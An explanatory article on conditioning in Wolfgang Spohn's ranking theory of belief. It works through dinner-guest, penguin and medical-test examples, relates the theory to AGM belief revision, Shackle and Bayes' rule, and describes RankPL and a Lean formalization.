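# Conditioning in ranking theory

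## Ranks as degrees of disbelief

Ranking theory is a formal theory of belief and how it should change. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn devised it in the early 1980s. It belongs to formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies rational belief with mathematical tools. The best-known theory in that field is subjective probability, which gives every claim a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Ranking theory instead uses whole numbers, called ranks, to measure how strongly a person disbelieves something, with 0 meaning no disbelief. Conditioning is the rule for changing the ranks when the person learns something new.

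Spohn first set out ranking theory in his Habilitation thesis of 1983 (the second thesis that German universities traditionally ask of future professors), as he recalls in *Précis von The Laws of Belief*, a 2014 summary of his book on the subject. He developed it to give an account of deterministic causation as refined as the existing accounts of probabilistic causation. *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, his 1988 paper, made the theory known. Its title is his original name for what most writers now call ranking functions. The newer name comes from the computer scientists Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl, and Spohn adopted it.

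### Possibilities, propositions and ranks

Suppose Clara has invited Anna and Ben to dinner. Exactly one of four things will happen: both come, only Anna comes, only Ben comes, or neither comes. Ranking theory calls such alternatives possibilities, or possible worlds, though they need not specify anything beyond the question being considered. A proposition is a set of possibilities, and it is true if the actual possibility is in the set. "Anna comes" is the set containing "both" and "only Anna", and its negation is the set containing the other two.

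A ranking function, written κ (the Greek letter kappa), assigns a whole number or infinity to each possibility, and at least one possibility must get 0. Say that Clara counts on Anna and has no idea about Ben:

| Possibility | Rank |
|---|---|
| Both come | 0 |
| Only Anna comes | 0 |
| Only Ben comes | 2 |
| Neither comes | 3 |

The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank among its possibilities. "Anna stays away" covers "only Ben" at 2 and "neither" at 3, so its rank is 2. For any two propositions A and B it follows that

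κ(A or B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}.

This is the minimum rule. It reflects the idea that a claim is only as hard to believe as the easiest way for it to be true, and adding a second, more far-fetched way does not make it any harder. A contradiction contains no possibilities and is given rank infinity by convention. Spohn compares possibilities to runners in a race for the top grade, 0, and propositions to teams that are each as good as their best runner. He adds in a note that the slower runners still matter because the team falls back on them if its best runner drops behind.

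Rank 0 does not amount to belief. "Ben comes" has rank 0 for Clara, but so does "Ben stays away", and she has no opinion either way. To believe a proposition is to disbelieve its negation, so Clara believes A when κ(not-A) is above 0. That same number is the firmness of her belief. The two-sided rank, τ (tau), puts belief and disbelief on a single scale:

τ(A) = κ(not-A) − κ(A).

It is positive for belief, negative for disbelief and 0 for neither.

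| Proposition | Its rank | Rank of its negation | Two-sided rank | Clara's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna comes | 0 | 2 | 2 | belief, firmness 2 |
| Ben comes | 0 | 0 | 0 | no opinion |
| At least one comes | 0 | 3 | 3 | belief, firmness 3 |
| Anna stays away | 2 | 0 | −2 | disbelief |

Spohn admits that expressing belief in terms of disbelief is clumsy, but he credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with convincing him that the negative terms are still the right ones. They also make the calculations easier. The ranks of propositions A and B determine the rank of "A or B", but their two-sided ranks do not. For example, Clara's two-sided ranks are 2 for "Anna comes", 0 for "Ben comes" and 3 for "at least one comes", and no general formula gives the third number from the first two.

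At least one of A and not-A always has rank 0. Some possibility has rank 0, and by the minimum rule, whichever of the two propositions contains it also has rank 0. So Clara can never believe both A and not-A, since that would require both to have ranks above 0.

The argument extends to all her beliefs at once. Clara believes a proposition exactly when it contains every possibility at rank 0, here "both" and "only Anna", because a single rank-0 possibility outside it would bring the rank of its negation down to 0. Since at least one possibility has rank 0, all her beliefs can be true together, so they are consistent. They are also closed under logic, because any proposition that some of them jointly entail also contains every rank-0 possibility, so she believes it too. A threshold on probability does not guarantee this. In a large lottery with one winner, each ticket very probably loses, but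 it is certain that one of them wins.

Real people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Spohn answers that the idealization enters earlier, when the objects of belief are treated as sets of possibilities. Two sentences that are true in the same possibilities then express one proposition, and a believer who grasps this already has perfect logical knowledge. This is a fair account of where the idealization enters, but the theory still describes how an ideal reasoner's beliefs are related rather than how people actually think.

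Spohn (2009) points out in *A Survey of Ranking Theory* that belief could also require a firmness above some number z greater than 0, much as people set a higher standard when they ask "Do you really believe that?". With z at 2, Clara would no longer believe that Anna comes but would still believe that at least one guest does. Consistency and closure would still hold, because "A and B" is always as firm as the weaker of its two parts. Spohn keeps the threshold at 0 and calls this a decision.

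### The second surprise

With the border at 0, an ordering of the possibilities would have been enough to determine all of Clara's beliefs so far. If "neither" had rank 30 instead of 3, she would believe exactly the same propositions. Spohn says he invented the numbers only to describe how beliefs change, and he started from a gap in the work of the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. That work grew into AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published its classic paper in 1985.

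When news is consistent with what a person already believes, she keeps all her beliefs and adds the news, with whatever follows. When the news contradicts her beliefs, she must give some of them up, and logic alone does not determine which. AGM theory therefore adds an ordering of beliefs by how reluctant she is to give each one up. Possibilities can likewise be arranged in layers, with those she does not disbelieve at the top, the least disbelieved of the others next, and so on down. On learning A, she comes to believe that the truth lies among the A-possibilities in the highest layer that has any. If Clara hears that Anna is ill and will stay away, the highest layer with a possibility in which Anna is absent contains "only Ben", and she concludes that Ben will come alone.

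Spohn shows that using layers for this is not arbitrary, because layerings correspond one to one with schemes of a certain kind. Such a scheme specifies in advance how a person would respond to each possible piece of information. Her beliefs after each response must be consistent and include the information, and further information compatible with them must simply be added.

The rule takes in a layering but gives back only a set of beliefs. *Ranking Theory*, a handbook chapter by the philosopher Franz Huber, shows the problem with an example. Sophia believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that Wednesday will be sunny, and that weather forecasts are always right. She is least reluctant to give up her belief about Wednesday and most reluctant to give up her trust in forecasts. On Monday she comes to believe that the forecast predicts rain for both days, so she gives up her belief about Wednesday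 and keeps the rest. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always right, and she has to decide which belief to give up. Her old ordering does not help because it dates from before she heard the forecast, and the theory has not supplied a new one.

Gärdenfors and Hans Rott later named the requirement that the theory violates here the principle of categorical matching. It requires a person's state after a change to be the same kind of thing as her state before it. In the 1988 paper, Spohn found only one earlier author who had stated the problem clearly, William Harper in 1976, and Harper was dealing with its counterpart for probabilities. Gärdenfors had a way of handling several changes in a row, but it kept the ordering of importance fixed. Spohn questions this, because the ordering is part of the person's state of mind and what she learns may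 change it. In *Ranking Functions, AGM Style* (1999), he wrote more bluntly that belief revision theory "does not deserve its name" without a solution.

### Two repairs that keep only an order

An obvious remedy is to specify how the layers change. Spohn considers two ways of doing this and rejects both. Clara's top layer contains two possibilities, that Anna and Ben both come and that only Anna comes. The next layer is that only Ben comes, and the lowest is that neither does. A mutual friend now tells Clara that Ben is coming.

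The first repair places all the possibilities that fit the news above all those that do not, and keeps the order within each group. Clara's new layers, from top to bottom, are "both", "only Ben", "only Anna" and "neither". The second repair moves only the best of the possibilities that fit the news to the top and keeps the others in their old order. Her layers are then "both", "only Anna", "only Ben" and "neither". Either way, Clara now believes that both guests will come.

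Suppose Clara next learns that Anna and Ben will not both come. Under the first repair she concludes that Ben comes alone, giving up her belief that Anna will come because of a friend's remark about Ben. This repair gives the news about Ben too much weight, since it makes even the most far-fetched possibility that fits the news more plausible than any that does not. Spohn thinks that only the most certain information could have such an effect, if any could. Under the second repair Clara concludes that Anna comes alone, and she would do so even if she had heard the news from Ben himself. This repair gives the news too little weight, since she abandons it as soon as any one consequence of her new beliefs proves false. Her conclusion should surely depend on whether she trusts the news about Ben more than she trusted her belief that Anna would come, but neither repair takes that comparison into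 account.

Spohn also objects that neither kind of change can be undone. At first "both" and "only Anna" shared Clara's top layer, so she had no opinion about Ben. The friend's message put them in separate layers. Neither repair can put possibilities from separate layers back into the same layer, because each keeps the old order within the groups it moves and places one group strictly above the other. If the friend calls back to say the message was a mix-up, no further update of either kind can restore Clara's original ordering.

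No one could work out from her new layers where that was, either. Suppose a second host, Dora, started with four separate layers: both; only Anna; only Ben; neither. Unlike Clara, she believed from the outset that Ben would come. The same message leaves Dora with the same layers as Clara, whichever repair they both use. Spohn traces the loss to a technical detail. When a layer empties, both repairs delete it and close the gap, so the new layers don't show where the gap was.

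The remaining objection concerns the order of the evidence. Let Clara start with a more open mind, believing only that at least one guest will come, so that "neither" sits alone below the other three possibilities. She then hears that Anna is coming and that Ben is coming. The layers she ends up with are these:

| What Clara hears | All fitting possibilities move up | Only the best move up |
|---|---|---|
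| Anna comes, then Ben comes | both; only Ben; only Anna; neither | both; only Anna; only Ben; neither |
| Ben comes, then Anna comes | both; only Anna; only Ben; neither | both; only Ben; only Anna; neither |
| Both messages at once | both; only Anna and only Ben together; neither | both; only Anna and only Ben together; neither |

In all six cases she believes that both guests will come. The cases differ in what she would believe if she learned that they will not both come. Under the first repair she would still believe the later message, and under the second the earlier one. She would treat the two guests alike only if the messages arrived simultaneously. Spohn grants that order may matter when pieces of information conflict, but these two do not, and he thinks that information normally just accumulates.

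He concludes that an account of belief change must take as input both the information and how firmly the person accepts it, since that firmness varies from case to case. He also concludes that layers must be allowed to be empty. Two people can then order the possibilities in the same way and still be in different states of mind, because the distances between their possibilities differ. A ranking function is just a layering whose layers are numbered and may be empty. In Clara's original ranks, for example, layer 1 is empty.

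When Clara's beliefs about Anna and Ben clash, the distances between ranks determine which she keeps. Clara believes with firmness 2 that Anna will come. Suppose she accepts the news that Ben will come with firmness 1, and then learns that they will not both come. After conditioning, she still believes that Anna will come but no longer believes that Ben will. If she had accepted the news about Ben with firmness 3, she would keep her belief about Ben and give up the one about Anna. With firmness 2, she would be undecided about which of them will come.

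These objections apply to two particular methods, but Spohn concludes that no method based on order alone will work. He argues later in the 1988 paper that a reasonable change shifts the possibilities that fit the news relative to those that do not, and that such a shift can leave empty layers, which a mere ordering cannot represent. This argument is conclusive only if one accepts that a reasonable change must be a shift of this kind. Both rejected methods have since found defenders, the first as Abhaya Nayak's "lexicographic revision" and the second as Craig Boutilier's "natural revision", and whether an ordering might suffice is still disputed.

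### Shackle's potential surprise

The minimum rule is older than ranking theory. The English economist G. L. S. Shackle had worked since the 1940s with what he called potential surprise, the degree to which a person would be surprised if something turned out to be true. It runs from 0 to 1. A contradiction has a surprise of 1, at least one of a proposition and its negation has a surprise of 0, and the surprise of "A or B" is the lower of the surprises of A and of B. Apart from the scale, Clara's ranks obey the same laws. Spohn, who thanks Levi for drawing his attention to Shackle, calls the similarity "amazing" and says that Shackle's informal explanations fit ranking functions perfectly.

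Shackle lacked a workable account of how surprising one thing would be given another, and therefore of how degrees of surprise change as a person learns. For the surprise of "A and B", he settled on the higher of two numbers, the surprise of A and the surprise of B given A, but he never defined the second. Ranking theory adds the two, and that sum in effect defines the conditional rank. For example, Clara disbelieves to degree 2 that Anna will stay away, and given that Anna does, she disbelieves to degree 1 that Ben will stay away too. Addition puts "neither comes" at 3. Shackle's rule would put it at 2, no more surprising than Anna's absence alone.

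According to Spohn, Shackle considered several versions of his rule for "and", including adding the degrees, but rejected addition for no convincing reason. The 1988 paper reports only that Shackle found his own rule simpler and less unrealistic. The choice had a large effect because taking the higher or lower of two numbers uses only their order. Shackle wanted his degrees to be true quantities, but his laws never use the distances between them, so for changing beliefs his functions are little more than the layerings that had already proved too poor.

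## How the rule works when a bird turns out to be a penguin

Over dinner Ben tells Clara that he looks after a bird named Tweety. She pictures something like a canary, which flies and is not a penguin. If she is wrong, she would sooner suppose that Tweety is some other flightless bird than that it is a penguin, and a penguin that flies would surprise her most of all. Her ranks are:

| Possibility | Rank |
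|---|---|
| Flies, not a penguin | 0 |
| Flightless, not a penguin | 1 |
| Flightless penguin | 2 |
| Flying penguin | 3 |

"Tweety is flightless" has rank 1, the lower of 1 and 2, so Clara believes with firmness 1 that Tweety flies. "Tweety is a penguin" has rank 2, so she believes with firmness 2 that Tweety is not a penguin.

Then Ben shows Clara a photograph in which Tweety is unmistakably a penguin. Plain conditioning first removes the two possibilities in which Tweety is not a penguin. The remaining ranks, 2 and 3, do not form a ranking function because neither is 0, so it then subtracts 2 from both. This puts the flightless penguin at 0 and the flying penguin at 1. Clara now believes, with firmness 1, that Tweety cannot fly. Her two-sided rank for "Tweety flies" has gone from 1 to −1, although the photograph showed nothing about flying.

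Ben might instead have said only that Tweety cannot fly, or only that it can. The table shows all three cases, with a dash for each possibility that the observation rules out.

| Possibility | Before | After "penguin" | After "flightless" | After "flies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies, not a penguin | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Flightless, not a penguin | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| Flightless penguin | 2 | 0 | 1 | – |
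| Flying penguin | 3 | 1 | – | 3 |

After the observation "flightless", Clara still believes that Tweety is not a penguin, but the firmness of this belief has dropped from 2 to 1. After "flies", it has risen to 3, because the only remaining possibility in which Tweety is a penguin is one in which he flies. An observation can weaken or strengthen a belief without overturning it, and a list of her beliefs would not show the change.

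### Conditional ranks

A single formula covers both steps. The conditional rank of B given A is

κ(B|A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

The rank of "flies" given "penguin" is 3 − 2 = 1, and the rank of "flightless" given "penguin" is 2 − 2 = 0. In *Belief Revision II*, Huber (2014) states the rule that if a person becomes certain of A, her new rank for each proposition B should be her old rank for B given A. If B is incompatible with A, its new rank is infinity, because "A and B" is a contradiction.

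Huber requires A to be the logically strongest proposition the person has become certain of. The photograph also makes Clara certain of a weaker proposition, that Tweety is a penguin or flies. If she conditioned on that instead, she would rule out only the flightless non-penguin. The flying non-penguin would stay at rank 0, and she would go on believing that Tweety flies, now with firmness 2.

Conditional ranks also describe what Clara was prepared to believe before she saw the photograph. She believes B given A when κ(not-B|A) is above 0. So even while she took Tweety for a canary, she believed that it was flightless given that it was a penguin. Once the photograph showed her that Tweety was a penguin, she believed unconditionally that it was flightless.

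A conditional belief is different from a belief in the "if … then" of elementary logic, which counts as true whenever its first part is false. Read this second way, "if Tweety is a penguin, it flies" is false only if Tweety is a flightless penguin. That possibility has rank 2, so at the start Clara believes the sentence with firmness 2. She also believes "if Tweety is a penguin, it is flightless", with firmness 3. According to Spohn's *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples*, the firmness of "if A then B" is the firmness of not-A plus the firmness of B given A. For the first sentence this is 2 + 0, so Clara believes it only because she thinks that Tweety is not a penguin. For the second it is 2 + 1. When the photograph makes her give up the belief that Tweety is not a penguin, the 2 disappears from both sums. She then no longer believes the first sentence but still believes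 the second, with firmness 1.

### What conditioning preserves

Plain conditioning always produces another ranking function if κ(A) is finite. Since κ(A) is the lowest rank among the A-possibilities, subtracting it from their ranks never gives a negative number, and those with the lowest rank end up at 0. Clara therefore has a complete set of ranks for the next observation, unlike Sophia when Tuesday turned out sunny.

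Differences between the surviving possibilities stay the same, because the rule subtracts the same number from each. If w and v both survive, then

(κ(w) − κ(A)) − (κ(v) − κ(A)) = κ(w) − κ(v).

A flying penguin is one rank worse than a flightless one both before and after Clara sees the photograph. Learning that Tweety is a penguin gives her no reason to change her mind about which kind of penguin is more likely.

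The order of two compatible observations makes no difference either. Suppose Clara becomes certain of A and then of B. The first step subtracts κ(A). By the time she learns B, its rank has become κ(B|A), and the second step subtracts that. The total is

κ(A) + κ(B|A) = κ(A) + (κ(A and B) − κ(A)) = κ(A and B).

The possibilities that remain after both observations are those in both A and B. The order of the observations doesn't affect which possibilities remain or the total subtracted, and a single observation of "A and B" gives the same result. If Clara hears that Tweety is flightless and then sees the photograph, the rule subtracts 1 and then 1 again. If she sees the photograph first, it subtracts 2 and then 0. Either way, the flightless penguin is the only possibility left, and it has rank 0. The argument requires "A and B" to have a finite rank. Two certain observations that exclude each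 other would leave no possibilities.

The two order-only repairs that Spohn rejected fail this test even when the messages are compatible. Plain conditioning passes because it treats each observation as certain and discards every possibility that conflicts with it. An ordering would also pass if the person deleted the excluded possibilities and kept the rest in order. The distances between ranks affect which things Clara believes only when evidence demotes possibilities without ruling them out, as her news about Ben did when it clashed with her belief about Anna. When all evidence is certain, the distances affect only how firmly she believes things.

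Like the rejected repairs, plain conditioning also has the fault that no later observation can undo it. If the photograph turns out to show a different bird, Clara cannot get back from her new ranks to believing that the bird is a canary. Spohn avoided this in his 1988 paper by giving the maximal degree of disbelief only to the contradiction. He called the ranks that survive, after the shift, the "A-part" of the ranking function, and he also kept the not-A possibilities at a finite distance.

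### What the subtracted number means

The rule subtracts the rank that the observation had just before Clara made it. This rank measures how strongly she disbelieved what she then learned, or how surprising it was. The photograph was surprising to her to degree 2, "flightless" would have been surprising to degree 1, and "flies" would not have been surprising at all. The corresponding step in Bayes' rule is to divide by the probability of the evidence.

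If the number is 0, at least one of Clara's rank-0 possibilities survives, and no surviving rank changes. She adds the new information to her beliefs without giving any up. If the number is above 0, the observation has removed all her rank-0 possibilities. She believed not-A and now has to give up that belief, perhaps along with others.

The new ranks do not show how surprising the evidence was. Suppose Dora knows of no penguins near the town, and ranks the flightless penguin at 20 and the flying penguin at 21. The photograph surprises her far more than it surprises Clara, but afterwards the two have the same ranks. Anyone who wants to know how surprising the evidence has been must keep a separate tally. The numbers in that tally add up to the original rank of all the observations taken together, and the order of the observations affects only how the total is divided among them. For example,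 the photograph surprises Clara less if she already knows that Tweety cannot fly, but if she sees the photograph first, learning that Tweety cannot fly does not surprise her.

### Observations that contradict current beliefs

The photograph contradicted what Clara believed, but the rule works the same way for expected and unexpected observations. It subtracts the observation's rank from the rank of each possibility that fits the observation, so the lowest-ranked of these moves to 0. The only requirement is that the observation has a finite rank, since otherwise there is no number to subtract.

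After learning A, Clara's rank-0 possibilities are the A-possibilities that had the lowest rank before, and these determine all her beliefs. The eight axioms that AGM theory lays down for a single revision follow from this, and Spohn goes through them one by one. The table uses Huber's names.

| Axiom | What it requires | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The new beliefs include all their logical consequences | This is true of the beliefs in any ranking function |
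| Success | The new beliefs include A | Only A-possibilities remain |
| Inclusion | The new beliefs contain nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs together with A | If κ(A) is 0, the new rank-0 possibilities are the old ones that lie in A. If it is above 0, the old beliefs contradict A, and everything follows from a contradiction |
| Preservation | If A is compatible with the old beliefs, all of them survive | κ(A) is then 0, and the new rank-0 possibilities are among the old ones |
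| Congruence | Logically equivalent news has the same effect | Equivalent sentences express the same set of possibilities |
| Consistency | The new beliefs are consistent unless A is a contradiction | The best A-possibility ends up at rank 0 |
| Conjunction 1 | Revising by "A and B" adds nothing beyond what follows from revising by A and then simply adding B | Learning "A and B" has the same effect as learning A and then B, so Inclusion applies to the second step |
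| Conjunction 2 | If B is compatible with the beliefs held after learning A, revising by "A and B" keeps all of those beliefs | For the same reason, Preservation applies to the second step |

Spohn restricts this result to ranking functions that give infinite rank only to the contradiction, because Consistency could otherwise fail. The photograph removes every possibility without a penguin, so Clara's ranks meet this condition before it but not after. Under plain conditioning, the axioms therefore always hold for her first observation, but later they hold only for observations compatible with what she is already certain of. Spohn derives the axioms for a milder update, which gives the excluded possibilities a finite rank instead of removing them. His choice of rank does not affect the resulting beliefs after a single step.

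He regards the agreement as confirmation of ranking theory. He also accepts that "if those axioms fall, ranking theory falls, too". The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz raises one challenge, to Preservation. An investigator believes that Paul committed a crime. A witness then provides a surprising alibi for Paul, and the investigator stops believing that Paul is guilty, even though the alibi is compatible with everything the investigator believed.

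Spohn's first reply is that the description is incoherent. Anyone who believes Paul guilty will also disbelieve that such a witness will appear, so Preservation does not apply. He then shows how the story could nevertheless be right, using these ranks:

| Possibility | Before | After "alibi" |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, no alibi | 0 | – |
| Guilty, alibi | 3 | 0 |
| Innocent, alibi | 6 | 3 |
| Innocent, no alibi | 9 | – |

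The investigator's belief in Paul's guilt drops from firmness 6 to firmness 3. (Spohn has the investigator accept the alibi with firmness 6 instead of with certainty, but the figures for guilt are the same.) If only firmness above 5 counts as belief, the investigator at first believes that Paul is guilty and has no opinion about an alibi, whose rank is only 3. After accepting the alibi, the investigator no longer believes that Paul is guilty, as Rabinowicz says.

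Clara's ranks for Tweety give the same result if belief requires a firmness above 1. By that standard, she at first believes that Tweety is not a penguin and has no opinion on whether it flies. When she learns that it cannot fly, she loses her belief that it is not a penguin. So Preservation holds when any firmness above 0 counts as belief, but it can fail when the threshold is higher. Spohn's defense of the axiom depends on keeping the threshold at 0, and he says he has not explored which axioms hold at other thresholds.

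### The rule as a program statement

*RankPL* (Rienstra 2017) builds the rule into a programming language. Probabilistic programming languages let a program draw values at random and then take account of an observation. RankPL works the same way, with ranks in place of probabilities. Its "ranked choice" statement offers two alternatives, the first normal and the second surprising to a stated degree. Its "observe" statement applies plain conditioning to the condition that follows it. A program produces a ranking of its possible outcomes, whereas an ordinary program produces one outcome.

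In one of Rienstra's examples, a program sets x to 10, chooses y, and then multiplies x by y. Normally y is 1, but it can be 2 with surprise 1 or 3 with surprise 2. A second version adds the statement "observe y > 1" just before the multiplication.

| Final value of x | Rank without the observation | Rank with "observe y > 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | – |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 1 |

The condition y > 1 has rank 1, so the statement removes the case y = 1 and subtracts 1 from the other two.

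Clara's ranks for Tweety could come from a similar program. Normally the bird is not a penguin, and it is surprising to degree 2 if it is one. A bird that is not a penguin normally flies, a penguin normally does not, and an exception in either case is surprising to degree 1. Adding up the surprises gives rank 0 to a non-penguin that flies, 1 to a non-penguin that does not, 2 to a penguin that does not fly, and 3 to a penguin that does. Each sum applies the conditional-rank formula, rearranged as κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B|A).

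A larger example is finding the fault in an electronic circuit. The circuit has five gates and should output, in binary, how many of its three inputs are on. The program treats the failure of any gate as surprising to degree 1 and lets a failed gate produce either output. With only the third input on, the circuit should output 1, but it outputs 2. After the program conditions on this observation, the only explanation with rank 0 is that the gate comparing the first two inputs has failed and wrongly signals that one of them is on, while the other gates work. Explanations with more than one faulty gate get higher ranks. For example, the output could also be 2 if the gates that produce the two output digits had both failed. That explanation had rank 2 before the observation and has rank 1 afterwards, because the wrong output was itself surprising to degree 1.

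The programmer describes how the circuit normally behaves and what went wrong, and conditioning finds the faults without instructions on how to search for them. Rienstra's interpreter, written in Java, explores the most plausible alternatives first, so it does not have to compute the whole ranking when only the best explanations matter. Rienstra later adapted the approach to the language Scheme in *Ranked Programming* (2019).

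If a program observes something of infinite rank, it fails, which can happen quickly with unreliable data. In another of Rienstra's examples, a robot works out its position from a map and two distance sensors, but an obstacle missing from the map distorts one reading. With plain "observe" statements, the program would fail after the third step. Rienstra instead uses a milder update that demotes positions that don't fit a reading without ruling them out, and the program finds the right position after the fourth step.

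### A machine-checked version

Linglib's *Ranking Functions and Iterated Belief Revision* puts Spohn's 1988 definitions, for finite sets of possibilities, into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It defines ranking functions, the rank of a proposition and the A-part, and proves the minimum rule, the Success axiom and the law that a proposition or its negation always has rank 0. All its ranks are finite, so an update can demote a possibility but never remove it.

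The library also covers four axioms that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed for two revisions in a row. Huber writes that ranking theory satisfies all four. According to Linglib, two of them hold only if each revision is firm enough. If every revision gives the news a firmness of exactly 1, there is a counterexample with only four possibilities, because such an update can weaken a belief that the person already held more firmly.

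Linglib's *Spohn (1988)* uses a weather example in which "sunny and warm" and "rainy and warm" have rank 0, "sunny and cold" has rank 1 and "rainy and cold" has rank 2. The A-part for "cold" subtracts 1 from the ranks of the two cold possibilities, leaving them at 0 and 1, just as "flightless" did for Tweety. An introductory comment in the file, which Lean does not check, gives "rainy and warm" rank 1, but the calculations use 0.

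## Two positive medical tests and Bayes' rule

Plain conditioning subtracts the rank of the evidence, much as Bayes' rule divides by its probability. A medical example shows how far this similarity extends. Anna takes a blood test for a rare disease, and her doctor disbelieves to degree 3 that she has it. A positive result would surprise the doctor to degree 2 if Anna is healthy and not at all if she is ill. The test never misses the disease, so the doctor gives infinite rank to a negative result in an ill patient.

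The doctor orders the test twice. Its errors are independent, so two false positives in a row are surprising to degree 2 + 2 = 4. The table lists the possibilities with a finite rank.

| Possibility | Before | After one positive | After two positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, both negative | 0 | – | – |
| Healthy, only the first positive | 2 | 0 | – |
| Healthy, only the second positive | 2 | – | – |
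| Healthy, both positive | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ill, both positive | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first positive result has rank 2, so conditioning subtracts 2. The disease moves from rank 3 to rank 1. The doctor still believes that Anna is healthy, but with firmness 1 instead of 3. The second positive result now has rank 1, and subtracting 1 leaves the disease at rank 0 and "healthy" at rank 1. The doctor now believes with firmness 1 that Anna is ill.

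A colleague works the same case in probabilities. One person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test is positive for everyone who is ill and for one healthy person in 100. Out of 100,000 people, 100 are ill and test positive, and 999 of the 99,900 healthy people also test positive. After one positive result, the probability that Anna is ill is 100/1,099, or about 0.09. A second test is positive for the same 100 ill people but for only about 10 of the 999 healthy ones, which raises the probability to about 0.91.

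| | Two-sided rank of the disease | Its probability | Its odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −3 | 0.001 | 1 to 999 |
| After one positive | −1 | 0.09 | about 1 to 10 |
| After two positives | 1 | 0.91 | about 10 to 1 |

The two columns of results match because each of the colleague's figures is 0.1 raised to the doctor's corresponding rank, so 0.001 is 0.1³ and 0.01 is 0.1².

### The ranking form of Bayes' rule

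The doctor knows how surprising a positive result would be in an ill person and in a healthy one, but wants to know how surprising the illness is given the result. Let H be a hypothesis and E the evidence. The formula for conditional ranks gives the rank of "H and E" in two ways:

κ(H and E) = κ(E) + κ(H|E) = κ(H) + κ(E|H).

Rearranging gives the ranking form of Bayes' rule,

κ(H|E) = κ(H) + κ(E|H) − κ(E).

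The original rule is P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E). In both versions the last term follows from the others. By the minimum rule,

κ(E) = min{κ(H) + κ(E|H), κ(not-H) + κ(E|not-H)}.

For the first test, the rank of a positive result is min{3 + 0, 0 + 2} = 2, so the disease gets rank 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. For the second test, the rank of a positive result is min{1 + 0, 0 + 2} = 1, so the disease gets rank 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

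A shorter calculation leaves out κ(E) altogether. Applying the rule to not-H as well as to H and subtracting one result from the other cancels κ(E), which leaves

τ(H|E) = τ(H) + [κ(E|not-H) − κ(E|H)],

where τ(H|E) is the two-sided rank of H after E. The bracket measures how much more surprising the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. Each positive result adds 2 − 0 = 2, which takes the disease from −3 to −1 and then to 1. In the corresponding form of Bayes' rule, the odds of H are multiplied by P(E|H)/P(E|not-H), here 1/0.01 = 100. Two multiplications by 100 turn odds of 1 to 999 into odds of about 10 to 1.

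The odds form makes mixed results easy to handle. Suppose the test sometimes misses the disease, and a negative result in an ill patient has rank 1. A positive result still adds 2 to the two-sided rank of the disease, and a negative one adds 0 − 1 = −1. After two positives and one negative, that rank is −3 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 0, which means the doctor has no opinion about whether the patient is ill.

Adding 2 for each result is correct only if the errors are independent. In his 1988 paper, Spohn calls A and B independent given C when κ(A and B|C) = κ(A|C) + κ(B|C), and the same holds when not-A replaces A or not-B replaces B. The two test results are independent given that Anna is healthy, and also given that she is ill. They are not independent when her health is unknown, because the first positive result makes the disease less far-fetched and so lowers the rank of a second one from 2 to 1. The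 colleague's probability for a second positive result likewise rises from about 0.01 to about 0.1. If false positives come from a harmless substance that stays in the blood, a healthy Anna who has tested positive once will do so again, so the second result adds nothing and the disease stays at −1.

Layers without numbers cannot express this. The best definition of independence Spohn could find for them makes A independent of B if neither learning B nor learning not-B changes whether the person believes A, disbelieves it or has no opinion. The disease then counts as independent of the first test, because the doctor believes Anna is healthy whatever the result. But a positive result provides half the evidence needed to overturn that belief.

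### Ranks as exponents

Translating a formula from probabilities to ranks turns products into sums, quotients into differences, and sums into minimums.

| Probabilities | Ranks |
|---|---|
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B\|A) | κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B\|A) |
| P(B\|A) = P(A and B) / P(A) | κ(B\|A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A) |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A excludes B | κ(A or B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)} |
| P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | κ(A) = 0 or κ(not-A) = 0 |

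Logarithms explain the first two lines, since they turn products into sums and quotients into differences, but they do not explain the third. For that, Spohn uses infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number and are studied in a branch of mathematics called nonstandard analysis. Let i be an infinitesimal, and suppose that every probability is of the same order as some power of i, meaning that the probability divided by that power is neither infinite nor infinitesimal. The rank is then the exponent. For example, 5i³ has rank 3, and so does i³ + i⁵, because i⁵ is negligible beside i³. Adding two probabilities therefore leaves the lower exponent, while multiplying them adds the exponents, so i² times i³ is i⁵. This explains why ranks obey the same laws of conditioning and independence as probabilities. Spohn credits the core of the idea to the statistician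 Kurt Weichselberger.

Computer scientists took up the connection in a series of conference papers in the 1990s, which went online in 2013. Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, treat each probability as a polynomial in a small number ε and take the lowest power of ε as the rank. In Anna's case the prior probability is ε³ and the rate of false positives is ε². Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities for the disease:

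after one positive: ε³ / (ε³ + (1 − ε³)ε²) = ε / (1 + ε − ε³)

after two positives: ε³ / (ε³ + (1 − ε³)ε⁴) = 1 / (1 + ε − ε⁴)

After one positive test, the probability of disease is of the order of ε, so the disease has rank 1. After two, it is about 1 − ε, so the disease has rank 0 and "healthy" has rank 1. The doctor got the same ranks by subtraction.

| ε | Disease after one positive | Disease after two positives |
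|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

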